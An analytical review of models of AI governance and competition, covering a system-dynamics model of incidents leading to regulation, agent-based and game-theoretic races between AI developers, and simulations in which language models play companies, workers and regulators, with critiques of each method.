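The bottom layer of the model, "Reality", contains the technology and the market for it. "Perception" contains the harm AI does now and may do later. "Response" contains lobbying, activism, public concern and regulation. Regulation in turn affects the technology.

Four core loops run through these layers. Each advance in capability speeds up further advances by providing better research tools and attracting investment. Safety research also benefits from better tools and from having more advanced AI to study, but it has to keep up with systems that are getting harder to control. If it falls behind, the risk of future harm rises. AI also harms society in the present, and both kinds of harm add to public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows capability. This balancing loop is the one that could produce a pause. Activists make harm lead to regulation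 sooner, while companies with a stake in AI obstruct this process.

Companies' obstruction of regulation can reinforce itself. As the economy comes to depend on AI, companies have more money to lobby against a pause, and continued development increases that dependence. Companies can also make binding rules seem unnecessary by adopting voluntary commitments with low standards, or use the word "safety" only for minor problems. Fear of losing to rival countries weakens regulation further, although agent-based models of AI races represent this effect more directly.

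### From an incident to a rule

Suppose an AI agent corrupts the patient records of several hospitals. The public first has to find out, which may take months, and employees who know the cause may keep quiet if the law doesn't protect whistleblowers. People who hear about it then have to care, and some will see it as an ordinary software fault. The grievance of those who do care has to become political pressure, which activists help to build and lobbyists resist. Finally, legislators have to write a rule, but a voluntary pledge from the company may persuade them that they don't need one.

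WillPetillo and colleagues find that every step in this path loses strength and adds delay. As an invented example, suppose each of the four steps passes on 70% of the strength it receives and takes six months. The rule would then arrive two years after the incident with 24% of the original strength (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

They conclude that anything that skips or shortens a step is valuable. Even a transparency law that looks too weak to matter could be important if it helps the government respond faster to later incidents. Their example is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill.

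They consider amplification even more important. The public might react more strongly than the incident alone would justify, because people misunderstand it, see it as a sign of worse to come, or want to punish the company. Politicians might also do more than voters demand. If the grievance step in the example passes on 120% instead of 70%, 41% of the original strength survives instead of 24%.

### How strong the limiter has to be

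WillPetillo and colleagues also built a much smaller model of a growing capacity and a limiter that holds it back. They describe its behaviour in words. The following equations are a reconstruction that reproduces this behaviour, not the team's own:

yearly change in capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

yearly change in limiter = k × (capacity − limiter)

The parameter a sets how fast capacity builds on itself, and k sets how strongly the gap between capacity and limiter produces new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

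yearly change in gap = (a − k) × gap

The gap therefore grows if k is below a, stays constant if they are equal, and shrinks if k is above a. Suppose capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0, and a is 0.5. If k is 0.6, capacity rises by 0.5 in the first year and the limiter by 0.6, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.9. Repeating this calculation for each later year gives these results.

| k | Capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventual level |
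|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 29.6 | Grows exponentially |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 | Grows by 0.5 a year |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |

When k is above a and the limiter starts at zero, capacity eventually levels off at its starting level times k / (k − a). Only the ratio of k to a determines whether growth stops. WillPetillo and colleagues report that the other settings in their model stretch or shrink the graph without changing its shape. Growth may still stop too late. If a is 0.5 and k is 0.51, capacity levels off at 51 times its starting level.

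The hospital example shows how amplification could affect whether capacity stops growing. Suppose k would be 2 if no strength were lost between harm and regulation. If 24% of the strength remains, k is 0.48 and capacity grows without limit, but if 41% remains, k is about 0.82 and growth stops.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) derives a similar threshold for public trust in governments that use AI to make decisions. In its model, trust and controversies over AI affect each other. In the long run, each step multiplies a disturbance by roughly ρ. If ρ is below 1, the system recovers, and modellers call it stable. The corresponding factor for the capacity gap is 1 + a − k, or 0.9 when k is 0.6. In both models, a single shock can move the system a long way, but the parameters determine whether it recovers.

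### Delay and erosion

The small model's limiter responds to the gap immediately and never weakens. Delay and weakening are the main problems in the larger model, and both are easy to add to the reconstructed equations.

For the first, the limiter responds to the gap from one or two years earlier. This table gives capacity's first peak or, when there is no delay, the level at which capacity settles.

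| Delay | k = 0.6 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| One year | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Two years | 15.8 | 8.6 |

With a one-year delay, capacity overshoots slightly and then settles at its old level. With a two-year delay, no value of k makes it settle, because each new limit is based on conditions that have already changed. For both values of k in the table, the swings grow and later peaks are higher than the first. A stronger response lowers the first peak but makes the later swings larger. Capacity falls during these swings, which in practice would require rules that take existing AI out of use. These results support the team's emphasis on response time, but they also mean that amplification cannot fully make up for a slow response.

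For the second, suppose lobbying removes 5% of the limiter each year. Capacity then never stops growing, however large k is. Once the limiter catches up with capacity, there is no gap left to produce new limits, so lobbying reopens the gap and growth resumes. If k is 0.75, capacity eventually grows by about 7% a year, compared with 50% a year with no limiter. A lasting pause would need support that continues after the visible danger has gone.

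### What a grievance of 0.5 means

The full model scores everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full AGI, where many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. One objection is that such scores give vague ideas false precision, since nobody can count grievance the way a company counts its stock.

Coyle (1999), in *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, made this objection using the example of a utility company preparing for the year 2000 computer bug. Scoring the company's ability to carry out its contingency plans from 0 to 1 looks reasonable but is ambiguous, because 0.5 could mean that half the plans would work or that every plan would be half effective.

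Multiplying such scores makes the problem worse. Three factors of 0.5 multiply to 0.125, but if the lowest factor alone decides the outcome, the answer is 0.5. World3's calculation of life expectancy involved a similar choice. In the hospital example, multiplying the four steps reduces k from 2 to 0.48, which is too weak to stop growth, but if only the weakest step matters, k is 1.4, which is strong enough when there is no delay.

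Coyle's main example is a 1977 model of the collapse of the Maya civilisation by Hosler and colleagues. In the theory they modelled, rulers under pressure ordered more monuments, which took workers away from farming, and the resulting hunger led the rulers to order still more. The modellers had to supply numbers such as the 75 years over which the elite averaged its monument building, and Coyle saw no evidence for that figure. In the simulation, about 3 million Maya die within ten years and the population falls to practically zero, although millions of Maya descendants still live in Guatemala. Coyle nevertheless found the diagram of the feedback loops useful because it showed that the theory could account for a collapse.

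The best reply is that leaving out a vague quantity is also a guess. In *Incorporating Soft Variables Into System Dynamics Models*, McLucas quotes Forrester's argument that omitting such a variable gives it an effect of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". McLucas accepts scores from 0 to 1 if the modeller first checks that a scale makes sense for the quantity, but objects to multiplying the scores like ordinary measurements. He cites Sterman's advice to measure these quantities where possible, for example with surveys, and to test how much the results depend on the guesses. Polls could presumably track public grievance about AI.

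WillPetillo and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that being specific doesn't require being confident. Choosing numbers exposed assumptions they had not noticed, and their list of open questions grew as they worked. They think the project's main value is that it makes their beliefs about cause and effect explicit, so anyone who disagrees with a result has to find the link that is wrong or missing. The simulation mainly checks whether those beliefs are consistent.

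Modellers disagree about how much a simulation adds to a diagram. The System Dynamics Society's *Why we do not always simulate* argues that a project without a quantified model can be just as rigorous, depending on the research question. The Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence* traces this dispute to the early 1980s. Homer and Oliva replied to Coyle that simulation nearly always adds value, even when the data are poor, because researchers can formally test it.

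WillPetillo and colleagues suggest that the speed and transparency of the response to incidents are among the most powerful variables in the camp's model. The model's diagram makes this plausible, but testing it would take a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary each uncertain parameter across a reasonable range and compare the effects. They left this for later because of limited time and tools. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* does vary its uncertain parameters, using Monte Carlo sampling.

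### Plausible by construction

The team also relied on its own sense of what was plausible, reconsidering the model's logic when a simulation produced an unreasonable outcome. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes a plausible outcome weak evidence for the model, because the team would have kept revising until it got one. Revising this way could also remove a correct but surprising result. Better evidence would come from data not used in the revisions, such as how quickly governments responded to past accidents in other industries.

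Major incidents happen at unpredictable times, but the model smooths them into a continuous incident rate, which also limits what it can show about them. Suppose legislators act only when grievance is above 0.8, and a scandal every two years pushes it to 1 for five months. Grievance then averages about 0.2, so a model that tracks the average would never produce a law, even though a real scandal might lead to one. The smoothing could also hide the value of having a bill ready before a scandal, since legislators may have only a few months afterward to pass it.

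## Agent-based models of developers racing for AI

The pause model treats the companies that build AI as a single group. In race models, each developer chooses between working safely and working fast. Researchers use these models to find the conditions under which competition leaves all developers worse off. In the best-known agent-based version, competition has this effect over a wide range of risks, but the exact range depends on the assumption that developers copy whichever rivals earn the most.

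### The 2016 model

Many of these models descend from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In its model, each team has a fixed capability and picks a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that destroys all of the AI's value.

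A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The weaker team can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. To prevent this, the leader keeps its own safety so low that overtaking isn't worth the extra risk:

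leader's safety = lead in capability / enmity (at most 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends this model to study a promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits.

Close races are the most dangerous in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safer when they don't know each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close.

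### Developers who copy success

The teams in the 2016 model work out what their rivals will do. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues instead modelled a population of developers who learn by imitation. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019) gives the derivations.

Developers meet in pairs and race to complete W steps. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one step per round, while an unsafe developer skips them and completes s steps. With s = 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes a 100-step race in 67 rounds. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers who tie share it. Each round brings in a little market revenue. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster wipes out everything it has gained with probability p.

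From time to time, a developer compares its average earnings per round with another's and may switch to the other's strategy:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × other's extra earnings))

The parameter β sets how strongly differences in earnings affect copying. At β = 0.01, a developer copies a rival who earns 100 more per round 73% of the time, and a rival who earns 100 less 27% of the time. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

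### The two thresholds

In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the race has 100 steps, so the prize is worth 100 per step. The market brings in only 4 per round, which is small enough to ignore. The next table gives average earnings per round as a multiple of the prize per step.

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s × (1 − p) | s × (1 − p) / 2 |

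If everyone is safe, each developer earns 1/2. If everyone is unsafe, each earns s × (1 − p) / 2. Everyone is therefore better off safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

Imitation sets a stricter condition. For safety to spread from one developer to all of them, the population has to pass through every mix of safe and unsafe developers. Averaged over all those mixes, a developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. Safety is therefore the likelier of the two strategies to take over if its row in the table has the larger total, 1/2 against 3s × (1 − p) / 2. This gives

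p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds for p are about 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, competition selects unsafe conduct, even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. At p = 0.5, for example, developers earn 0.5 each if all are safe and 0.375 if all are unsafe. But an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 0.75, and the safe rival earns nothing.

Han and colleagues calculated that a population of 100 is unsafe 81% of the time at p = 0.75 but almost never at p = 0.9. They also included a copycat strategy, which is safe in the first round and then repeats the rival's last move. Copycats make no difference in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it.

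Han and colleagues report that the upper threshold rises when more than two developers compete, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the others. When the calculation is extended to larger races with s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises quickly, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33.

| Developers in each race | Safety wins by imitation if p is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
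| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

Han and colleagues recommend outside intervention, such as rewards or sanctions, between the two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, developers become safe without intervention. Below the lower threshold, they argue that enforcing safety would be over-regulation, because the gain in speed outweighs the risk and everyone earns more by being unsafe. Members of the team note in The Conversation that there are hundreds of AI races, from marketing tools to military hardware, and that regulation could stifle some of them.

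The argument against regulating low-risk races is weaker than it looks, because it depends on counting earnings per round. A developer who finishes a 100-round race in 67 rounds gets credit for the time saved, as if another equally valuable race were about to start. That assumption fits a company that releases one product after another. But if developers can win the prize only once, as may be true of AGI, and finishing early has no value in itself, the thresholds become 0 and 0.67, so developers are better off being safe at any level of risk.

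The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the developers. If a disaster in the original model caused outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.03. The upper threshold would stay at 0.78 because developers wouldn't bear that harm. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies best to failures that mainly hurt the developer, such as a faulty product that nobody buys.

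In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter, so developers compete for revenue in each round. That revenue depends partly on the chance that customers discover unsafe work and refuse the product. If that chance is 60% per round, unsafe development is better for all developers when the risk p is below 0.22. Imitation still leads developers to choose safety at every level of risk, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught. When p is below 0.22, the problem is therefore the reverse of the one in a short race, and a regulator would have to encourage risk-taking.

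If customers never discover unsafe work, always being safe wins only when p is above 0.64, but the copycat strategy wins when p is above 0.25. Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity can keep a long race safe even when monitoring is weak. However, the 0.25 threshold depends on a generous assumption in the model's payoffs that a copycat runs no risk of disaster, even though it works unsafely in every round after the first when its rival is unsafe. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5.

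Han and colleagues also suggest that announcements that AGI is imminent could make development less safe, because developers who expected a long race would then expect a short one.

### Races on networks

These results assume that any developer can race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed developers on networks where each races and imitates only its neighbours. They left out the copycats and simulated about 1,000 developers on most networks. For scale-free networks, in which a few developers have far more neighbours than the rest, they averaged 25 runs on each of ten networks.

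| Network | Effect on safety in a short race |
|---|---|
| Square grid, four or eight neighbours each | Almost none |
| Scale-free | Large at intermediate risk, little or none at low risk |
| Scale-free, with neighbours often linked to each other | Larger still |
| Scale-free, with earnings divided by number of links | Almost none |

The effect comes from the hubs' earnings. Suppose a hub races 50 neighbours, with s = 1.5 and p = 0.5. An unsafe hub earns 37.5 while its neighbours are safe, but only 18.75 once they copy it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 25. Once both hubs' neighbours have copied them, a developer linked to both hubs sees the safe one earning more. Dividing earnings by the number of links removes the hubs' advantage, so they no longer stand out to developers choosing whom to copy.

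Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with those that had the most links. In short races at p = 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development among the others. Converting the next most connected developers had a smaller effect, which soon levelled off. In a fully connected population, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

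In long races, converting only the largest hub, one developer in 1,000, to safe conduct was usually enough to make the whole population safe. At p = 0.1, where developers earn more by taking risks, the same step suppresses useful innovation, which is a worse outcome by the model's own standard. Hubs can also spread unsafe conduct in long races at risk levels where safety would be better for everyone.

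Cimpeanu and colleagues propose regulating a few influential developers instead of everyone. This seems reasonable for a large industry in which some companies compete in dozens of markets and many smaller ones follow them. It's less relevant to a race for AGI among a few laboratories that all compete with one another, which is closer to the fully connected case. The result also depends on each hub collecting a separate prize from each of its races.

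### Users, media and regulators

In Han and colleagues' model, the chance that customers discover unsafe work is fixed. Later models make it depend on what other people do. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates developers and users who can pay for media reports about which developers are safe. Bad coverage costs a developer its reputation and therefore its users. This can make safe development spread without government action, but it fails if the reports are unreliable, if users find them too expensive, or if safety costs too much.

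*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. Its five user strategies differ in when people adopt the AI and how often they check its output. Regulators set the punishment for unsafe development, and weak enforcement allows unsafe developers to survive or even dominate. But unlike the other players, the regulators do not adapt, so the model can't show companies lobbying them, which was central to the pause model.

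These models matter most for long races. In the short race, neither threshold depends on the chance of exposure, because a developer that loses some revenue along the way can still win the prize. Users and journalists would have more influence if exposure could also make a developer lose the prize, for example by leading a government to block its final product.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most models assume a winner-takes-all arms race. Several AI systems may instead share the market, and developers sometimes cooperate on safety tests. The review's open questions include how public scandals and users' trust affect risky races.

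### The 2026 model of competing firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses algebra rather than simulation. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of "doom" if it gets there first. Doom harms every firm, whereas a disaster in Han and colleagues' model harms only the unsafe winner.

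When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics, and argues that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment.

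Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the chance that AGI brings doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, that chance falls because each firm has room to invest in safety as well as speed, while above it the chance rises. Limiting access to chips could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous and a fragmented one safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, binding commitments to safety and a cautious public AI project can help in some circumstances.

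The effect of adding competitors differs between models. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) found that at least two competitors are needed to create the danger, but that further ones make everyone less reckless. In this model, players compete by doing more of an unsafe activity, which threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. One likely reason for the difference is that each extra player reduces the others' chances of winning, while dying remains just as bad. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms too slow to deploy AI, because each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. A policy on the number of AI companies therefore needs evidence about which situation applies.

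### What simulation adds

Han and colleagues' main results did not need simulation either. The thresholds come from comparing four payoffs, and a formula like 1 − 1/(3s) covers every value of s at once. It also shows which details don't matter, such as the exact size of the prize once it is large enough.

Simulation is useful when developers differ in ways that a formula can't easily handle. The four payoffs alone don't determine the effect of converting the largest hub, because it also depends on who copies whom and in what order. But each run covers only one set of parameter values. Cimpeanu and colleagues kept market revenue and the cost of safety fixed throughout, so their results don't show whether a few safe hubs would be as effective if safety were much more expensive.

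### A few laboratories that think ahead

The main objection to the imitation models is that they assume a large population that learns by copying, whereas the frontier of AI has only a handful of companies, with strategists who try to anticipate their rivals. Imitation also needs many races, so that developers can see which strategies worked, but a race to AGI may happen only once, and if the disaster kills everyone, nobody can learn from it.

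Imitation may stand in for market pressure, since investors and staff move to the companies that seem to be winning. This is plausible for speed, which investors can see, but less plausible for the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened.

We can check how much the objection matters using the payoffs for the short race. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns s × (1 − p) and a safe one earns 1/2, so safety is the better choice when p is above 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 when s is 1.5. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer always earns more than a safe one.

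| Chance of disaster (p) | Better for both | Population that imitates | Two laboratories that think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Both safe or both unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Both safe or both unsafe |

The conflict between private and shared interests at risks from 0.33 to 0.67 does not depend on imitation, but the threshold of 0.78 depends on it. Above 0.67, two laboratories that trusted each other could agree to be safe, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Without that trust, both could stay unsafe even at a risk of 0.9, where the imitation model predicts safety. Regulation might therefore still be useful at high risk, mainly to assure each laboratory that the other is being careful.

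*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about how real competitors behave. The experiment paired 338 online participants in races with s = 1.5. Winners risked losing all their earnings, and this risk rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same race, gives the imitation model's predictions when earnings strongly affect copying.

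| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

Participants did not switch to safety at high risk, although the model predicts they would. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model close to the data only by making earnings matter much less and random changes more common. The resulting match is weak support for the model, because its four strategies would already produce 50% unsafe choices if they were equally common. Each participant also played only one race, so they could not copy more successful players.

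The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Participants' attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

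## Simulations in which language models play companies and workers

In the race models, each developer follows a rule that the modeller wrote, such as copying rivals who earn more. Since 2023, many researchers have replaced such rules with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The program describes a role and a situation in words, the language model replies with an action, and the program works out the consequences and writes the next description. This allows more varied behaviour than a fixed rule. However, the results can depend heavily on which language model is used, and researchers have rarely tested them properly against human behaviour.

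In the earlier example of firms deciding whether to buy an AI tool, the rule gave a firm with three adopters among its ten contacts a 14% chance of adopting. With a language model, the program would instead send a prompt that describes a small printing firm, states that three of the ten firms it knows have bought the tool, and requests a yes or no. The prompt's wording and the choice of language model, rather than a parameter set by the modeller, would determine how strongly firms imitate each other. The modeller could measure this only by running the simulation.

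### One turn with four AI developers

In a 2026 simulation of the race to AGI, four language models each play their own developer: Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each company has computing hardware, capital and influence. It also has scores from 0 to 100 for how far ahead it plans, how open it is, how much risk it tolerates and how democratic it is. The United States and China have similar scores, but nobody plays them. Each turn represents one year and has six steps.

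1. Each country's supply of computing hardware grows, and a scheduled event may occur, such as new tariffs on AI hardware.
2. The companies can send one another short messages. Each then writes out its reasoning and proposes up to two actions without seeing the other proposals. It can buy hardware, speed up its country's infrastructure, invest capital, build influence, weaken a rival's influence, lobby its government, or publish a narrative that shifts some company's values.
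3. A jury made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini checks each proposal against the company's resources and values. A company can revise its proposal twice before it loses its turn.
4. The program carries out all the actions at once. If companies request more hardware than their country can supply, they share it in proportion to their requests. For example, if three companies ask for 80, 60 and 60 units and the country has only 100, they get 40, 30 and 30.
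5. A second jury of the same three models scores the world's prosperity and each company's conduct.
6. A third jury, again of the same models, adjusts the two countries' values by up to five points, using the median of the three votes.

The builders ran dozens of three-year games. A breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work made the companies more open, and partial nationalisation made them gather resources. Prosperity scores were higher in games where the companies exchanged messages. Claude consistently improved the most from its starting position, but no company achieved a dominant win, which required twice the runner-up's score. The builders describe the simulation as a proof of concept and want more and longer runs before drawing firm conclusions.

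The companies also can't do safety research or agree to slow down, because neither is among their seven possible actions, and they always tell the truth about what they do. How hard they race depends partly on the scoring. They bought more hardware and invested more when resources counted for more in the final score, and held back when conduct counted for more.

The juries are another weakness, because three of the four players (Claude, GPT and Gemini) are on every jury, but DeepSeek is not. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) cites evidence that language models tend to favour their own output. This bias cannot fully explain Claude's lead, since GPT and Gemini have the same advantage. Having each model play every company in turn would show whether the lead comes from Claude or from Anthropic's starting position.

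### Wages in a simulated Chinese labour market

In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give language models a smaller role. They simulate 1,000 Chinese workers over five years. A language model makes the workers' decisions, and fixed rules determine most of the consequences. The starting mix of ages, occupations and wages comes from national statistics. Each worker has a routine, manual, cognitive or managerial job with low, medium or high exposure to AI.

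Every year, the language model reads a few sentences about each worker. If the worker's job is highly exposed, it reads that AI is rapidly replacing the work, that colleagues keep getting laid off and that the worker feels anxious every day. The model replies with one word: upgrade (learn AI skills), migrate (change occupation), resist (stay put) or exit (leave work). For an unemployed worker, it chooses whether the worker looks for a job. The program then applies rules such as these.

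| Event | Fixed rule |
|---|---|
| Worker succeeds in upgrading | Wage rises by 21% |
| Worker fails to upgrade | Worker loses 5% of a year's wage |
| Worker stays in a highly exposed job | Wage falls by 25% |
| Unemployed worker looks for a job | 57% chance of finding one |
| Layoffs | 3% a year |

In the main run, the best-paid tenth of workers earned 5.27 times as much as the worst-paid tenth at the start and 7.66 times as much at the end. Average pay rose from 247,000 to 379,000 yuan in the top group and from 47,000 to 50,000 yuan in the bottom group. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.325 to 0.388.

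Hu and colleagues attribute the widening gap to AI, but their comparison suggests AI is less important. They repeated the simulation 30 times, with and without the effects of AI, and also let workers choose at random. The table gives the pay ratio after five years.

| Who decides | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Random choice | 5.68 | 5.77 |

If these runs also started at about 5.27, more than half of the increase under the language model happened without AI. When workers chose at random, AI made no clear difference.

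Much of the widening probably comes from the 21% raise. When Hu and colleagues removed the raise, the gap still widened, but by less. They took the figure from research showing that people with AI skills earn about 21% more than average, but in the simulation each successful upgrade brings another 21%, so a worker who succeeds five years in a row earns 2.6 times the original wage. The main run had 1,673 successful upgrades among 1,000 workers, so many must have received the raise more than once. The model also has no employers, so the raise stays the same however many workers learn the same skills.

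The number of workers in highly exposed jobs fell from 180 to 1. Hu and colleagues cite this as a sign that language models behave more flexibly than fixed rules. But Hu and colleagues also use a fixed rule that gives workers in these jobs a 54% chance of leaving each time they make a decision. If nobody moved into these jobs, this rule alone would leave about 4 of the 180 after five years.

The ratio rose with every language model tested, but by different amounts. The main run used GLM-4-Flash. The final ratio was 8.78 with Qwen3, 9.49 with Llama 3.1, and 9.82 with DeepSeek-V4. The increase was almost twice as large with DeepSeek-V4 as with GLM-4-Flash, although the starting population and the rules were the same.

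Hu and colleagues also tested a 3,000-yuan training subsidy for workers who earn less than 80,000 yuan. Successful upgrades rose from 1,673 to 1,807. From the third year on, the pay ratio was lower than without the subsidy, but the Gini coefficient did not clearly fall. Between 93% and 97% of eligible workers took the training each year. Real programmes rarely reach nearly everyone who qualifies, so the simulation may overstate the benefit.

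This near-unanimity is a common problem. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the main concerns about the method. If 60% of real workers would accept an offer but a language model always gives the most common answer, all the simulated workers accept. Such differences can change which policy looks best, as they did in Rahmandad and Sterman's epidemic model.

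### Language models in the regulation game

The results can reverse when a different language model plays. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a game with three roles, with the same model playing all three in each game. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them.

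Safe AI is worth 4 points to the user. A developer earns 4 points from a sale, loses 0.5 if it makes the AI safe, and loses 1.5 if a strict regulator catches it breaking the rules. The developer therefore scores higher by complying under a strict regulator (3.5 points instead of 2.5) and by breaking the rules under a lenient one (4 instead of 3.5). The regulator loses either 0.5 or 5 points by enforcing the rules and gets a reward for catching an unsafe developer.

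In some games, users could see the regulator's reputation and trusted AI only if that reputation was good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a companion study that adds journalists and other commentators to the game, restates the theoretical finding that safe development requires this kind of conditional trust. The next table compares the theory with the most common choices in single-round games.

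| Situation | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation hidden, enforcement expensive | Users trust, developers break the rules, regulators are lenient | Users mostly refuse to trust | Users trust, developers comply, regulators enforce |
| Reputation visible, enforcement cheap | Users trust, developers comply, regulators enforce | As in theory | Users refuse, developers break the rules, regulators are lenient |
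| Reputation visible, enforcement expensive | Users refuse, developers break the rules, regulators are lenient | More trust and compliance than in theory | As in theory |

Making the regulator's reputation visible increased trust among players run by GPT-4o and destroyed it among those run by Mistral. The simulation's results would therefore support opposite decisions about publishing regulators' records, depending on which model was used.

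GPT-4o's refusals are especially odd in the games where unsafe AI is still worth 0.8 points to the user. Refusing earns nothing, so trusting is better whatever the developer and regulator do. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have absorbed real people's partial distrust of AI from its training data. The refusals might make it a more realistic user, or they might mean it ignored the payoffs. Only a comparison with people playing the same game could distinguish the two explanations.

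GPT-4o's results were closer to the theory's predictions when the game lasted ten rounds. The players acting as developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, whereas cooperation among Mistral's players dipped and then recovered. Small changes in wording also affected the results. When reputation was visible and enforcement costs were low, GPT-4o's players mostly cooperated, but giving one of them a short personality description, such as a user who avoids risk, usually made distrust and rule-breaking the most common outcome.

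Buscemi and colleagues conclude that choosing a different language model is like recruiting a different sample of people for an experiment. That seems right, but nobody knows what population GPT-4o represents, whereas a researcher can at least describe whom a sample of people represents.

### Reasons and memories

The best argument for using language models is that fixed rules leave out much of what people do. Unlike rule-based agents, language models can bargain in words, tell stories and respond to events that the modeller did not foresee. They can also write down their reasons, so if a simulated company suddenly starts lobbying, a researcher can read its messages and reasoning to look for an explanation.

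The reasons a language model writes for its choices are useful clues, but they may not be the real causes. Larooij and Törnberg point out that it is virtually impossible to determine why a language model gives a particular answer. In a rule-based model, by contrast, a researcher can trace every choice back to a rule.

A language model may also be repeating something from its training data. In a 2025 experiment by Ashery and colleagues, pairs of language models repeatedly chose between options such as the letters F and J. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Whole populations settled on a shared choice, which Ashery and colleagues presented as a social convention emerging spontaneously.

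Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the models' training data already covered how such games end. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy. Fewer predicted that the whole population would converge.

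Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination by training data is an important problem but does not explain their main findings. Barrie and Törnberg's test shows that convergence alone is not enough to tell a new convention from a remembered one. It does not prove that the models relied on memory, because a player can recognise a game and still respond to what happens in it.

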